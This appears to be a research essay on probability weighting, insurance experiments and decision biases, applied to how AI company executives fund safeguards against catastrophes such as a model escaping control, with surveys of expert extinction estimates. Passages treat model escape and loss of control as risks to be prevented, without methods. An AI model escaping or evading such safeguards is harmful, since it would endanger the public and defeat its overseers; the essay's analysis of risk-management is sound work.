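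A third experiment found the same preference for protection against likely losses. In *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity*, 117 students in Rotterdam decided whether to buy insurance that might not pay out. For the buyer, such insurance is equivalent to prevention, because it makes an uncovered loss less likely but still possible. In one choice, they could pay €1.40 to reduce their chance of losing €17.50 from 10% to 2%. The price always equalled the reduction in expected loss.

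The students became about 4 percentage points more likely to buy insurance for every 10-point increase in the chance of a loss. This was true even of students who, in a separate set of lotteries, showed the usual overweighting of small probabilities and underweighting of large ones. If they had used the same weights for both kinds of choice, and had no strong diminishing sensitivity, they should have been most willing to insure against the least likely losses. Since no loss had a chance below 10%, the experiment does not show what they would have done about a 1% risk. The students also bought less insurance when they did not know how likely it was to fail, and a company considering a new AI safeguard is usually in the same position.

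### Protection that might fail

In their original 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky introduced "probabilistic insurance", a policy with a small chance of not paying a valid claim. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, used a simpler version to measure how much people dislike imperfect protection. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of burning down each year. The median amount they would pay was $700 a year for ordinary fire insurance and $500 for a policy with a 1% chance of not paying after a fire.

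That 1% adds very little risk. A fire followed by a refused claim has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and an expected loss of $6.25 a year, yet the students wanted $200 off the price. Expected utility theory cannot explain this with any plausible level of risk aversion. In one calculation by Wakker and colleagues, a person who would pay $700 for full insurance should pay about $693 for the imperfect policy.

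Professionals reacted similarly. Seventy-five money managers considered insurance on an international investment. Full cover was worth $1,000, but they would pay $750 if there was a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay.

Wakker and colleagues point out that most protective measures resemble the imperfect policy. Burglar alarms and new tyres make harm less likely but do not rule it out, and the same is true of most AI safeguards. If executives reacted like the students, they would pay about 30% less for a safeguard that failed 1% of the time than for one that never failed, although the imperfect safeguard would remove 99% of the risk.

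The comparison with expected losses is just as relevant to a safety budget. The expected loss from a fire was $625, and the students would have paid 12% more than that for complete protection. The imperfect policy had expected payments of about $619, but the students would have paid 19% less than that for it. The earlier calculation for a 1% catastrophe, which used the recent pooled estimates, showed the same pattern.

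Wakker and colleagues explain the students' answers by the steepness of the weighting curve near zero. Using a formula by Prelec and assuming no diminishing sensitivity, they predict a discount of about 23%, not far from the 29% in the survey. The 1992 curve predicts only about 4%. But Prelec's formula also implies that the students should have been willing to pay about $6,500 for full insurance, more than nine times what they said. Diminishing sensitivity would lower that figure, but it would have to be very strong to bring it near $700.

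How a safeguard fails also matters. Wakker and colleagues asked 57 MBA students about a policy that always paid 99% of the damage and one that paid all of it 99% of the time. The median student valued the first policy at 95% of full insurance and the second at 50%. By analogy, executives might readily fund a system that reliably limits the damage from a model's escape but undervalue one that almost always prevents the escape.

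These surveys asked hypothetical questions, and they drew attention to a chance of failure that insurance companies rarely mention. Wakker and colleagues think this silence helps sell insurance because it lets buyers feel certain that they are covered. By the same reasoning, if a safety team reports that a safeguard has a 1% failure rate, executives may cut the safeguard's funding by far more than 1%.

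But people who dislike imperfect protection don't necessarily buy too little of it. In *Probability weighting and insurance demand in a unified framework*, Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin (2022) modelled buyers who choose how much cover to take, at a price that reflects the chance that the insurer won't pay. Overweighting a small chance of loss makes any cover more attractive, and this usually outweighs the effect of overweighting the chance that the insurer fails. They estimated weighting curves for 77 participants in a Munich experiment and applied them to a 1% risk, with insurance priced at 10% above its expected payments. On average, probability weighting increased demand for insurance as long as a claim had at least a 5% chance of being paid.

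### What households pay for small deductibles

The strongest market evidence for overweighting comes from car and home insurance in the United States. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied the deductibles, the part of each loss that the customer pays, chosen by 4,170 households. Each household chose one for its home, one for car collisions and one for other damage to the car. Barseghyan and colleagues estimated how likely each household was to make a claim, using more than a million yearly records for each type of policy. These estimates averaged 8.4% for homes, 6.9% for collisions and 2.1% for other car damage.

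Many households paid much more for a low deductible than they could expect it to save them on claims. The evidence suggested that this was mostly because they gave too much weight to the chance of a claim, rather than because they disliked losses that left them poorer. Barseghyan and colleagues could separate the two explanations because the households chose among several deductibles. People who mainly dislike large losses will pay relatively more to reduce a deductible from $1,000 to $500 than from $500 to $250, while people who overweight the chance of a claim will pay extra for both reductions.

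| Estimated chance of a claim | Weight in the households' choices | Weight on the 1992 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 6% |
| 5% | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 16% | 17% |

The two sets of weights are similar, even though one comes from real purchases and the other from 25 students' hypothetical choices. But they have different implications for prevention. Reducing a risk from 5% to 2% lowers the households' weight by about 3 percentage points, the same as the true reduction, but lowers the weight on the 1992 curve by almost 5 points. In this respect, the households' weights resemble the straight-line curve discussed earlier.

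An executive who weighted probabilities as the households did would overpay for insurance against a rare loss but spend about the right amount on a safeguard that made the loss somewhat less likely. Any overspending on prevention would come from reducing a very small risk to zero. The households' choices contain little information about how people value that reduction, because almost everyone has some chance of making a claim.

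Barseghyan and colleagues also considered whether loss aversion alone could produce these weights. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, described earlier, loss aversion strong enough to make households treat 2% as 8% would also make them treat 10% as about 38%, far above the 16% implied by their choices. This kind of loss aversion therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

The households may have misjudged how often they would make a claim. Barseghyan and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish this from probability weighting, since a person who thinks the chance is 8% behaves like one who knows it is 2% but gives it a weight of 8%. The distinction would be important for a company, because better risk estimates could correct a misjudged probability but might have no effect on probability weighting.

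### Floods and other rare, large losses

Experiments by Paul Slovic and colleagues in 1977 and a study by Mark Browne and colleagues in 2015 both found less demand for insurance against unlikely, severe losses than against likely, mild ones. Expected utility theory predicts the opposite, and overweighting small probabilities should make people even keener to insure against disasters. Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin asked whether probability weighting could explain the discrepancy.

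Cumulative prospect theory predicts even stronger demand for insurance against disasters than expected utility theory does, as long as people exaggerate smaller probabilities by a larger multiple. Nearly all the usual weighting curves have this property over the relevant range. Probability weighting can explain why people pay too much to insure against modest losses, but it makes their lack of flood insurance harder to understand.

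Their comparison of floods and washing machines illustrates the problem. From 2014 to 2018, about 0.87% of the properties insured through the US National Flood Insurance Program had a claim each year, and the average loss was $67,500, for an expected loss of $584 a year. A washing machine has a 25% to 29% chance of breaking down and costs $249 to repair on average, for an expected loss of $62 to $72. On the 1992 probability weighting curve, a risk-averse household would want full flood cover at any price up to about 4.2 times the expected loss, or about $2,400 a year, but full cover for washing machine repairs only up to about 1.1 times the expected loss.

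Diminishing sensitivity works in the other direction, and some economists have suggested it as the explanation. With the recent pooled estimates, it lowers the most a household would pay for cover to about 1.1 times the expected loss for the flood and 0.8 times for the washing machine. This narrows the gap, but flood cover should still be easier to sell.

The smooth curves have another problem when losses can vary in size. Many of them, including the 1992 curve, are infinitely steep at zero. Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin show that a customer with such a curve would always buy some insurance against the worst losses, whatever the price. They call this prediction unrealistic.

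Several proposed explanations for underinsurance depend on what people believe about the probability of a loss. In two sets of experiments, participants who learned the exact odds did not underinsure against rare disasters, which suggests that people outside the laboratory underestimate the odds or never think about them. In another experiment, people kept underestimating rare losses even as they learned more about them. Such errors would reconcile low demand for flood insurance with CPT, because the weighting curve applies only to a probability that someone has noticed and estimated. An AI company whose staff regularly publish estimates of catastrophic risk may therefore behave more like the participants who knew the odds than like a household on a flood plain.

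Another explanation is social. In an experiment by Andreas Friedl and colleagues, people found insurance less attractive when a disaster would strike everyone around them at once, perhaps because they compare their losses with other people's. AI executives might likewise worry less about a catastrophe that would ruin their rivals too. Tan's race model predicts similar indifference for a different reason.

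People who lack flood insurance have not necessarily neglected prevention. They may have raised the house above the flood line, or they may expect the government to pay for the damage. The evidence shows that people do not always overreact to rare disasters, but it cannot show how much an AI company would spend to prevent one. Trout relies on research on firms in other industries, which is more relevant to that question than data on household insurance.

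### Predicting one choice from another

Another test of the theory is to measure people's attitudes to risk in lotteries and then predict what insurance they will buy. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, did this with 1,730 students and online workers. They used lottery choices to estimate each person's probability weighting, loss aversion and attitudes to larger and smaller amounts. Participants then chose how much to insure against a possible loss of money they had earned earlier in the experiment, in 12 situations with different prices and chances of loss.

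In the lotteries, most people showed the familiar pattern of overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones, and the median participant weighed losses 2.7 times as heavily as gains. People with stronger probability weighting bought a little more insurance, especially when the loss was unlikely, but the relationships were weak. Even for the model whose predictions best matched the differences between people, actual cover was only 0.8 percentage points higher for each 10-point increase in predicted cover.

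Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor used 17 models, including CPT, to predict how much insurance people would buy, and all 17 did worse than random guesses. The models failed partly because they greatly overestimated how much people respond to price. A simple expected utility model predicted a response more than six times as strong as the real one. The models also predicted that people would insure at least as much of an unlikely loss as of a likely one, but people insured less of the unlikely loss, as in Shafran's experiment and the Rotterdam one.

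Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor also fitted a model with probability weighting to some of each person's insurance choices and used it to predict the rest. The model predicted those choices less well than simply assuming that each person would always buy their own average amount of insurance, so the problem was not only that lotteries and insurance feel different.

For an AI company, this suggests that past safety budgets may predict the next one better than measurements of its executives' weighting curves. The curves also vary widely between people. For the Munich participants, Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin calculated the highest price at which someone would still buy any insurance against a 1% chance of losing half their wealth. Assuming typical attitudes to money, this price was about 2 times the expected loss for a person near the bottom of the range of probability weighting, 12 times for the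 median person and 44 times for one near the top. Replacing the chief executive could therefore change a company's response to a rare catastrophe more than any average bias would.

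## Unknown odds, learning from experience, and group decisions

Participants in most of the lottery and insurance experiments knew the odds, decided alone and bore the result themselves. An AI company's executives have only rough estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, and they usually decide in committees. Many other people would share the damage, and the executives' pay may rise more after a successful gamble than it falls after a failed one. They have also seen earlier releases go well. Each of these differences could move safety spending away from the level the lottery results suggest, some raising it and others lowering it.

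### Learning the odds from experience

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared two ways of learning about a risk. They gave each of 100 students at the Technion in Israel three of six choices. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option, and each click showed a sample result from that option. They could click as often as they liked before making a choice for real money, at 2 cents a point. The table shows how many students took the gamble in four of the six choices.

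| Choice | Told the odds | After sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or an 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Win 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 for sure, or an 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |

The students who read the odds roughly followed the fourfold pattern, and those who sampled reversed it. The first choice is the closest to prevention, because it offers a small, certain loss in place of an unlikely, larger one. The certain loss was slightly smaller than the gamble's expected loss of 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

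Small samples explain much of this. The typical student clicked about 15 times per choice. On average across the choices, 78% of students saw the rare result less often than expected from its probability. In the first choice, all 12 students who had seen the loss of 32 less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

The same thing can happen to a company. If each model release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of 50 releases without one is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Out of 100 companies with 50 releases each, about 60 would have no catastrophes and might conclude that the risk was negligible. The other 40 would average 1.3 catastrophes each, and might put the risk at about 2.5% per release. The average estimate across the companies would be correct, but most of them would underestimate the risk.

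People also rely more on what they saw most recently, which effectively makes a small sample even smaller. Hertwig and colleagues could predict 75% of the students' choices from the second half of their samples, but only 59% from the first half. If each release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, a manager who remembers only the last ten releases has about a 90% chance of remembering no catastrophe.

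*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. When people learned from samples instead of stated odds, their choices shifted by 10 to 13 percentage points on average, depending on the measure, toward giving rare events less weight. The shift was about 20 points when one option was safe, but much smaller when both were risky. Paying to eliminate a risk resembles a choice with a safe option, while paying to halve it resembles a choice between two risky ones. Experience may therefore reduce spending most on eliminating a risk altogether, which is where CPT predicts the greatest overspending.

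Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of the choices where people decided how much to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome. But when Wulff and colleagues looked only at people whose samples closely matched the true probabilities, they still found a gap in five of the six problems with enough data. Recent results had extra influence only when people could choose when to stop sampling. A company that decides when it has tested a model enough may be open to the same bias.

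None of this proves that CPT's weighting curve is wrong. As *Experience and rationality under risk* points out, the original research on the gap measured people's choices, not their weighting curves. Wulff and colleagues reviewed estimates of the curves of people who learned from experience. Twelve analyses found that these people underweighted rare events, and 14 found overweighting. Differences in method may partly explain the conflict.

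An executive could underestimate a risk because of a clean record and then overweight the estimate. Suppose the true risk is 1% but the executive believes it is 0.1%. On the 1992 curve for losses, 0.1% has a weight of 0.84%, so the two errors nearly cancel out when the choice is whether to eliminate the risk. But a safeguard that halves the risk would lower its weight by only about 0.3 percentage points, while the true risk would fall by 0.5. The executive would therefore spend too little on that safeguard, judged by the company's true expected losses.

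People may neglect catastrophes less than other rare events. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which people who learned from experience underweighted rare outcomes, but less so when those outcomes were also extreme. Rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremity, so people still underweighted outcomes that were both rare and extreme.

### What a record of safe releases can teach

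Hertwig and colleagues give an example of how people with the same statistics can disagree. Parents who look up a childhood vaccine read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures afterwards. Their doctor knows that figure too, but has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure result. A similar disagreement could arise in an AI company between staff who write risk assessments and staff who have released many models without a disaster.

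Most executives at such a company learn in both ways. Shafran's experiment is a better guide to their behavior than experiments with pure sampling, because his participants knew the odds. Even so, at the higher price, fewer and fewer of them bought protection against the rare loss. Executives might therefore fund a safeguard after reading a risk report, but their support could fade as time passes without a failure.

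A clean record is stronger evidence against a large risk than against a small one. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% per release. After 50 safe releases, the executive should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 39%, which reduces the average estimate only from 0.55% to 0.45%. The same record would almost rule out a risk of 10% per release, since the chance of 50 safe releases in a row would then be only about 1 in 200.

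Those calculations assume that the risk stays the same, but more powerful models may be more dangerous. If the risk started at 0.01% and doubled with each new model, a company would have a 90% chance of releasing ten models safely, and would then face a risk of about 10% with the eleventh. Its record of ten safe releases would be a poor guide to that risk.

Experience can't teach executives about the worst outcome, extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it. Anyone who can look back at past releases will find that none of them ended humanity, however high the risk was. Hertwig and Wulff (2021) note in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* that descriptions can inform people about things that nobody will ever experience. To judge the risk of extinction, executives have to rely on arguments, models and other people's estimates.

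AI companies can learn from smaller disasters and false alarms, though the lessons may conflict. Hertwig and Wulff contrast two reactions in South Korea. Many people there shrug off each new North Korean missile test after decades of tests that led to no attack. Yet the country responded to COVID-19 faster than most others, and many observers attribute that speed to its mishandling of a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. A minor AI accident might likewise prompt a company to spend more on safety, while a series of false alarms might lead it to spend less.

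*Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2025) found greater loss aversion among the 18% of participants who had already experienced an extreme event, such as a severe illness. These participants did not clearly differ from the others in how much weight they gave to a 5% chance. Executives who have had such an experience might therefore want a larger safety budget without wanting to spend a larger share of it on preventing catastrophes.

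A company can also simulate the experience it lacks. In a field experiment with the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, Emirmahmutoglu and colleagues found that telling employees about the risk of phishing (fraudulent messages that aim to steal information) made them less likely to fall for it, and so did sending them a simulated attack. Phishing is much more common than an AI catastrophe, but a drill in which a model appears to escape might also keep executives from forgetting the risk.

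On balance, experience should push spending against rare catastrophes below what the lottery results suggest, at least until something goes wrong. The effect on ordinary harms is smaller, because a company sees enough of them to learn roughly how often they happen.

### When the odds are unknown

Even a company with no record would differ from a participant in a lottery experiment, because nobody could tell its executives the exact odds. Emirmahmutoglu and Aurélien Baillon's experiment with €300 at stake measured how people treat rare events when they don't know the exact odds.

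The 99 participants, students in Rotterdam, knew that a bag contained tickets with numbers from 1 to 200, but not how many tickets there were or which numbers were on them. Each student chose six numbers. In one version, the student could win €300 if the ticket drawn had one of certain chosen numbers. In the other, the student received €300 in cash at the start and could lose it. The events covered one to six numbers, so their probabilities would range from 0.5% to 3% if every number were equally likely.

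Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu measured each event's "matching probability". This is the known probability at which a student is indifferent between a lottery and a bet on the event with the same amount at stake. If a student treats a bet on one number as equal to a lottery with a 1.5% chance, the matching probability of that number is 1.5%. The student might have a reason to expect that number, so a high figure doesn't prove overweighting. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu therefore tested whether each student's answers were consistent with one another. For two events E and F that cannot both happen, they calculated

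m(E) + m(F) − m(E or F)

where m is the matching probability. The result should be zero for someone who treats unknown odds like known ones, whatever that person believes about the bag. A positive result means that the two events carry more weight separately than together.

In the version with losses, the median result was between 0.75 and 0.95 percentage points for combined events whose probability would be 2% to 3% if every number were equally likely. The effect was weaker for gains, and about a third of the students were close to neutral. The others overweighted rare events mildly or extremely, and no group neglected them.

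This overweighting adds to the probability weighting in CPT, because a matching probability compares an uncertain event with a lottery whose probability people already distort. If executives treat a vague 1% risk like a known risk of 1.5%, its weight on the 1992 curve rises from 4.0% to 5.2%. Unknown odds would therefore raise spending on eliminating a catastrophe above what the lottery results suggest. They could instead lower spending on partial safeguards, since ambiguity can make small probabilities harder to tell apart, as in the prevention model described earlier.

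### Considering threats one at a time

The same results apply to the lists of threats that companies use to plan safeguards. Suppose a company faces a 0.5% chance that a model escapes and a separate 1.5% chance that someone steals it. A safeguard that prevents escapes eliminates a 0.5% risk if executives consider escapes alone, but only reduces a 2% risk to 1.5% if they consider both threats together. In the Rotterdam experiment, students gave the equivalent change more weight when they considered the smaller event alone. For losses, the median difference was 0.75 percentage points, more than the 0.5 points that the safeguard would remove.

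A long list of threats could therefore enlarge the budget, as it would if people weighted each outcome without regard to rank. Emirmahmutoglu similarly warns that people may buy too much insurance if they consider each danger separately instead of buying a package. A company could guard against this by first agreeing on the total risk and then dividing it among the threats. But if it spends less against catastrophes than the social benchmark, the longer list might bring its spending closer to the right amount.

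Describing a threat may also make it seem more likely. Hertwig and Wulff cite research in which people who imagined an event, such as committing an armed robbery and getting arrested, then judged it more likely. A team that writes a vivid scenario for each threat could raise executives' probability estimates without new evidence.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu repeated part of the experiment online with a different method, the median difference between separate and combined events fell from 0.15 to 0.05 percentage points and was only marginally significant. That check covered only one comparison, for gains, where the original effect had been weakest.

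A more serious limit is that the experiment drew the students' attention to each event. A company might overspend on the ten threats on its list but spend nothing on an eleventh that nobody has thought of, so its total spending could still be too low.

### Risks that people share

A disaster caused by advanced AI could harm a whole industry or society at once. Manghi and Di Cagno tested whether people take a risk less seriously when others face it too. Each of the 91 participants had €20 and a 5% chance of losing it all. They stated the most they would pay to eliminate that risk if a separate random draw decided each person's outcome, and if a single draw decided for everyone. Each participant's own risk was the same in both cases.

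Participants would pay €2.21 on average to eliminate the individual risk and €1.92 to eliminate the shared one, about 13% less. Both amounts are far above the expected loss of €1 and exceed CPT's predictions for the same choice, which are €1.65 with the 1992 estimates and €0.97 with the recent pooled ones. Estimates from the participants' own answers to earlier lottery questions fit better. The median participant weighted a 5% chance of a loss as 11% and showed almost no diminishing sensitivity, which implies a payment of about €2.20.

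This is some of the best evidence that people overpay to eliminate a small risk, but it comes from one small experiment, and the paper contains a few statistical inconsistencies. For example, one test implies 100 participants instead of 91. Manghi and Di Cagno also found that people would pay less of a hypothetical €100,000 to eliminate the risk of nuclear war than to eliminate the risk of a fatal illness. They count this as further evidence for the effect of sharing, but the two dangers differ in many other ways.

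Manghi and Di Cagno suggest that people find some comfort in facing a risk together, which fits the insurance experiment by Friedl and colleagues. This effect is separate from who pays for harm to outsiders, because the participants' own losses didn't change. If executives react the same way, they will spend modestly less on preventing a shared catastrophe. A manager who would otherwise pay 2.2 times the expected loss would pay 1.9 times.

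### Decisions by committee

All these participants decided alone, but several people usually have a say in a company's safety budget. Discussion might correct their individual biases or reinforce them, and experiments on individuals cannot show which. But we can use the differences between individuals to work out how voting rules would affect a group's decision if discussion changed nobody's mind.

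Suppose each member of a five-person committee resembles a random participant in the Rotterdam experiment. Since a third of the participants were close to neutral about unknown odds, about 79% of committees would have a majority who overweight rare events. Only about a tenth of the participants were extreme, so fewer than 1% of committees would have an extreme majority. A simple vote would therefore remove the most extreme reactions but leave the milder bias in place. But if any member could block a release, the most worried person would decide, and about 41% of committees would include at least one extreme member.

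A committee could also correct the errors that come from small samples, but only if its members have had different experiences. If five people have each seen 50 separate trials, they have seen 250 in total, and the chance that none of them has seen an event with a 1% chance per trial is about 8%. For five executives who have all worked on the same 50 releases, that chance is about 60%. Recruiting someone from an industry with a history of disasters might improve the committee's judgement more than adding another colleague who has worked on the same releases without seeing a disaster.

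Group decisions could therefore make a company more or less cautious than the average lottery participant. A rule that lets one person stop a release should make it more cautious, while a majority that shares the same uneventful history could make it less so.

### How pay affects risk-taking

The chief executives in List and Mason's experiment risked their own money, but a company's executives may gain from its successes without sharing fully in its losses. Lefebvre and Vieider (2013), in *Risk Taking of Executives under Different Incentive Contracts*, studied this problem with 96 students in Lyon, most of them in economics or business. Each student ran an imaginary company for 15 rounds and invested all its assets in one of two projects in each round. The riskier project always had the lower expected value. A student who always chose the safer one could expect to finish with a company worth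 almost 30 percentage points more.

Half the students owned a tenth of their company's shares and could not sell them until the end. The others received new stock options in every round, which gave them the right to buy shares later at that round's price. They could exercise the options at a profit if the share price rose. If it fell, the options were worthless unless the price recovered, but the students owed nothing.

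The students with shares chose the inferior, riskier project 38% of the time, and the students with options chose it 49% of the time. Almost all the difference came from students whose earlier options had all fallen below their exercise price. They chose the riskier project 72% of the time, compared with 29% for students whose earlier options were all profitable.

Probability weighting encouraged risk-taking in this experiment. Among the students with shares, those who overweighted a 10% chance of winning money took the risky project 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 30% to 33% for the others. The risky project usually had a lower chance of success and a larger reward, so the first group gave too much weight to the reward. The same bias that makes a rare catastrophe look more threatening to an AI developer could also make an unlikely technical breakthrough look more attractive. But when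 all of a student's earlier options were worthless, the incentive to gamble was so strong that probability weighting no longer led to more risk-taking.

The experiment did not test rare catastrophes, and the students had only small sums at stake. The shares also rewarded long-term results while the options could pay out after a single round, so Lefebvre and Vieider acknowledge that the groups differed in more than the form of pay. Still, paying executives in options could offset the effect of probability weighting on prevention. If a catastrophe with a 1% chance would wipe out a company, an executive with $10 million in shares and accurate weights would value eliminating that risk at $100,000. An executive with $2 million in options would value it at $20,000 with accurate weights. On the 1992 curve, leaving aside diminishing sensitivity, that figure rises to about $80,000, still less than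 the shareholder's.

Options should therefore push spending on prevention below what the lottery results suggest, but how far below depends on how the company is doing. Executives whose options have gained a lot of value have almost as much to lose as shareholders. If the company then falls behind and its share price drops, they have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from a gamble, at a time when they may already be tempted to cut corners to compete.

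## What executives and AI researchers say about rare disasters

The calculations so far assume that executives have a probability in mind when they decide how much to spend on safety, but research on managers suggests that many do not. AI researchers and company leaders often estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but their estimates range from almost zero to 99%. CPT predicts too much prevention at some of those probabilities and too little at others.

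### How managers think about risk

March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared decision theory with what executives said about their own decisions. According to *What Is Risk to Managers?* (Christoffersen, Holzmeister and Plenborg, 2023), their evidence came from interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives, interviews with 129 executives at Canadian and American firms, and survey answers from 509 executives in Canada and the United States.

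March and Shapira concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability. Managers tended to count only bad outcomes as risk. In the first set of interviews, 80% asked about the worst outcome or the maximum loss before judging an uncertain prospect. Some also treated probability as part of risk, but even they cared more about the size of the loss. Most thought risk should be expressed as a number, but said they did not evaluate it that way themselves.

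An executive who ignored probability completely would see no benefit in a safeguard that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, but might gladly pay for a system that limited the damage. CPT's usual curve, by contrast, predicts a strong reaction to that reduction in probability.

March and Shapira also found that managers distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. Participants in lottery experiments are gambling in this sense, because they cannot change the odds. An executive who believes a skilled safety team can control the danger may not think about a new model the way those participants think about a lottery.

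Later studies mostly agree. Shapira, in *Risk Taking*, surveyed 700 managers and found that they build scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. Coleman (2007), in *Risk and decision making by finance executives*, varied the facts of hypothetical cases and found that the changes barely affected how much risk finance executives took. Riabacke (2006), in *Managerial Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, interviewed 12 managers at two Swedish forestry companies. Only one said he tried to calculate risk, and four said they would avoid a risk altogether if the consequences could be "catastrophic" for the organisation. The sample is small, so this is only weak evidence, but the four managers' response resembles the special value that CPT gives to eliminating a risk.

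Probability played a bigger role in the largest test. Christoffersen and colleagues asked 4,287 managers of small and medium-sized Danish companies to rate the riskiness of a hypothetical investment from 1 to 7. The investment had a worst, a middle and a best case. Managers rated it as riskier when the worst case was more likely and when the worst case's returns were lower. Likelihood had, if anything, the larger effect. However, the chance of the worst case ranged from 5% to 55%, so the experiment included no rare disasters.

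Christoffersen and colleagues found no sign that managers multiplied the chance of a loss by its size. A higher chance raised the risk rating by about the same amount whether the loss was large or small. Both expected value and CPT require multiplication. If executives only add, they will value a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe no more than the same cut in the chance of a $10 million incident, and they will neglect the catastrophe. But a seven-point scale could hide multiplication. If managers treat each step up the scale as, say, a doubling of the danger, multiplied risks will look like added ones.

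The Danish managers were given the probabilities, which may explain why they used them. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which only 22% of participants asked for probabilities when they evaluated risky management decisions. The paper adds that people and firms often treat the chance of a very large loss as zero. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, for example, chemical firms considered such an accident too unlikely to think about. The paper also describes the opposite reaction, in which people buy protection simply because a frightening risk exists, however small its probability. Insensitivity to probability can therefore lead to too much spending or too little, depending on whether the danger has caught someone's attention.

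### What AI researchers estimate

The largest survey of AI researchers' views is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, the group contacted people who had published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Different respondents received different questions about catastrophe.

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
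|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%. On the 1992 curve, CPT's prediction switches from too much prevention to too little at a probability of about 10.5%, so the researchers' estimates fall on both sides of the switch. The median researcher would overvalue a small cut in the risk by about 40%, while one whose estimate matched the mean of 16.2% would undervalue it by about 17%.

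The median in the third row, for loss of control, is twice the median for AI catastrophes of all kinds, even though loss of control is only one of those kinds and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the disaster more believable. The students in Rotterdam similarly gave rare events more weight when they considered them separately.

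Wording can change estimates far more than that. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for other unlikely events. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training might make them less prone to this effect, and they note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates.

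The estimates also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, although Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague and found no evidence of a large bias. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection could affect such estimates. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject were asked a similar question beforehand, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. That is about three times the researchers' mean, though the wording and the date also differed.

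About 70% of respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which gives little support to the idea that experts see too much spending on safety. Respondents did not single out catastrophes. Of 11 possible problems over the next 30 years, 86% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 73% for AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. These answers are about society's priorities, and people who publish at AI conferences may have no influence over a company's budget.

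### What people at the companies say

People closer to those budgets have given higher estimates. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed a departing colleague's warning. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. His personal estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists similar figures of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and as much as 20% from Elon Musk.

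Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his earlier estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase necessarily means extinction, so his figures are not directly comparable with Hubinger's. The same paper quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he does not say there how likely he thinks that threat is.

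Some estimates are much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers it effectively zero.

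The table applies the slope of the 1992 curve to these estimates, assuming that each person means the risk that remains after the safety work they expect.

| Who | Stated probability | Perceived value of a small cut, as a multiple of its true value |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Above 10% | About 1.0 or less |
| Amodei | 25% | 0.7 |
| Irving | About 50% | 0.6 |
| Williams | 70% | 0.7 |
| Yampolskiy | 99% | 3.5 |

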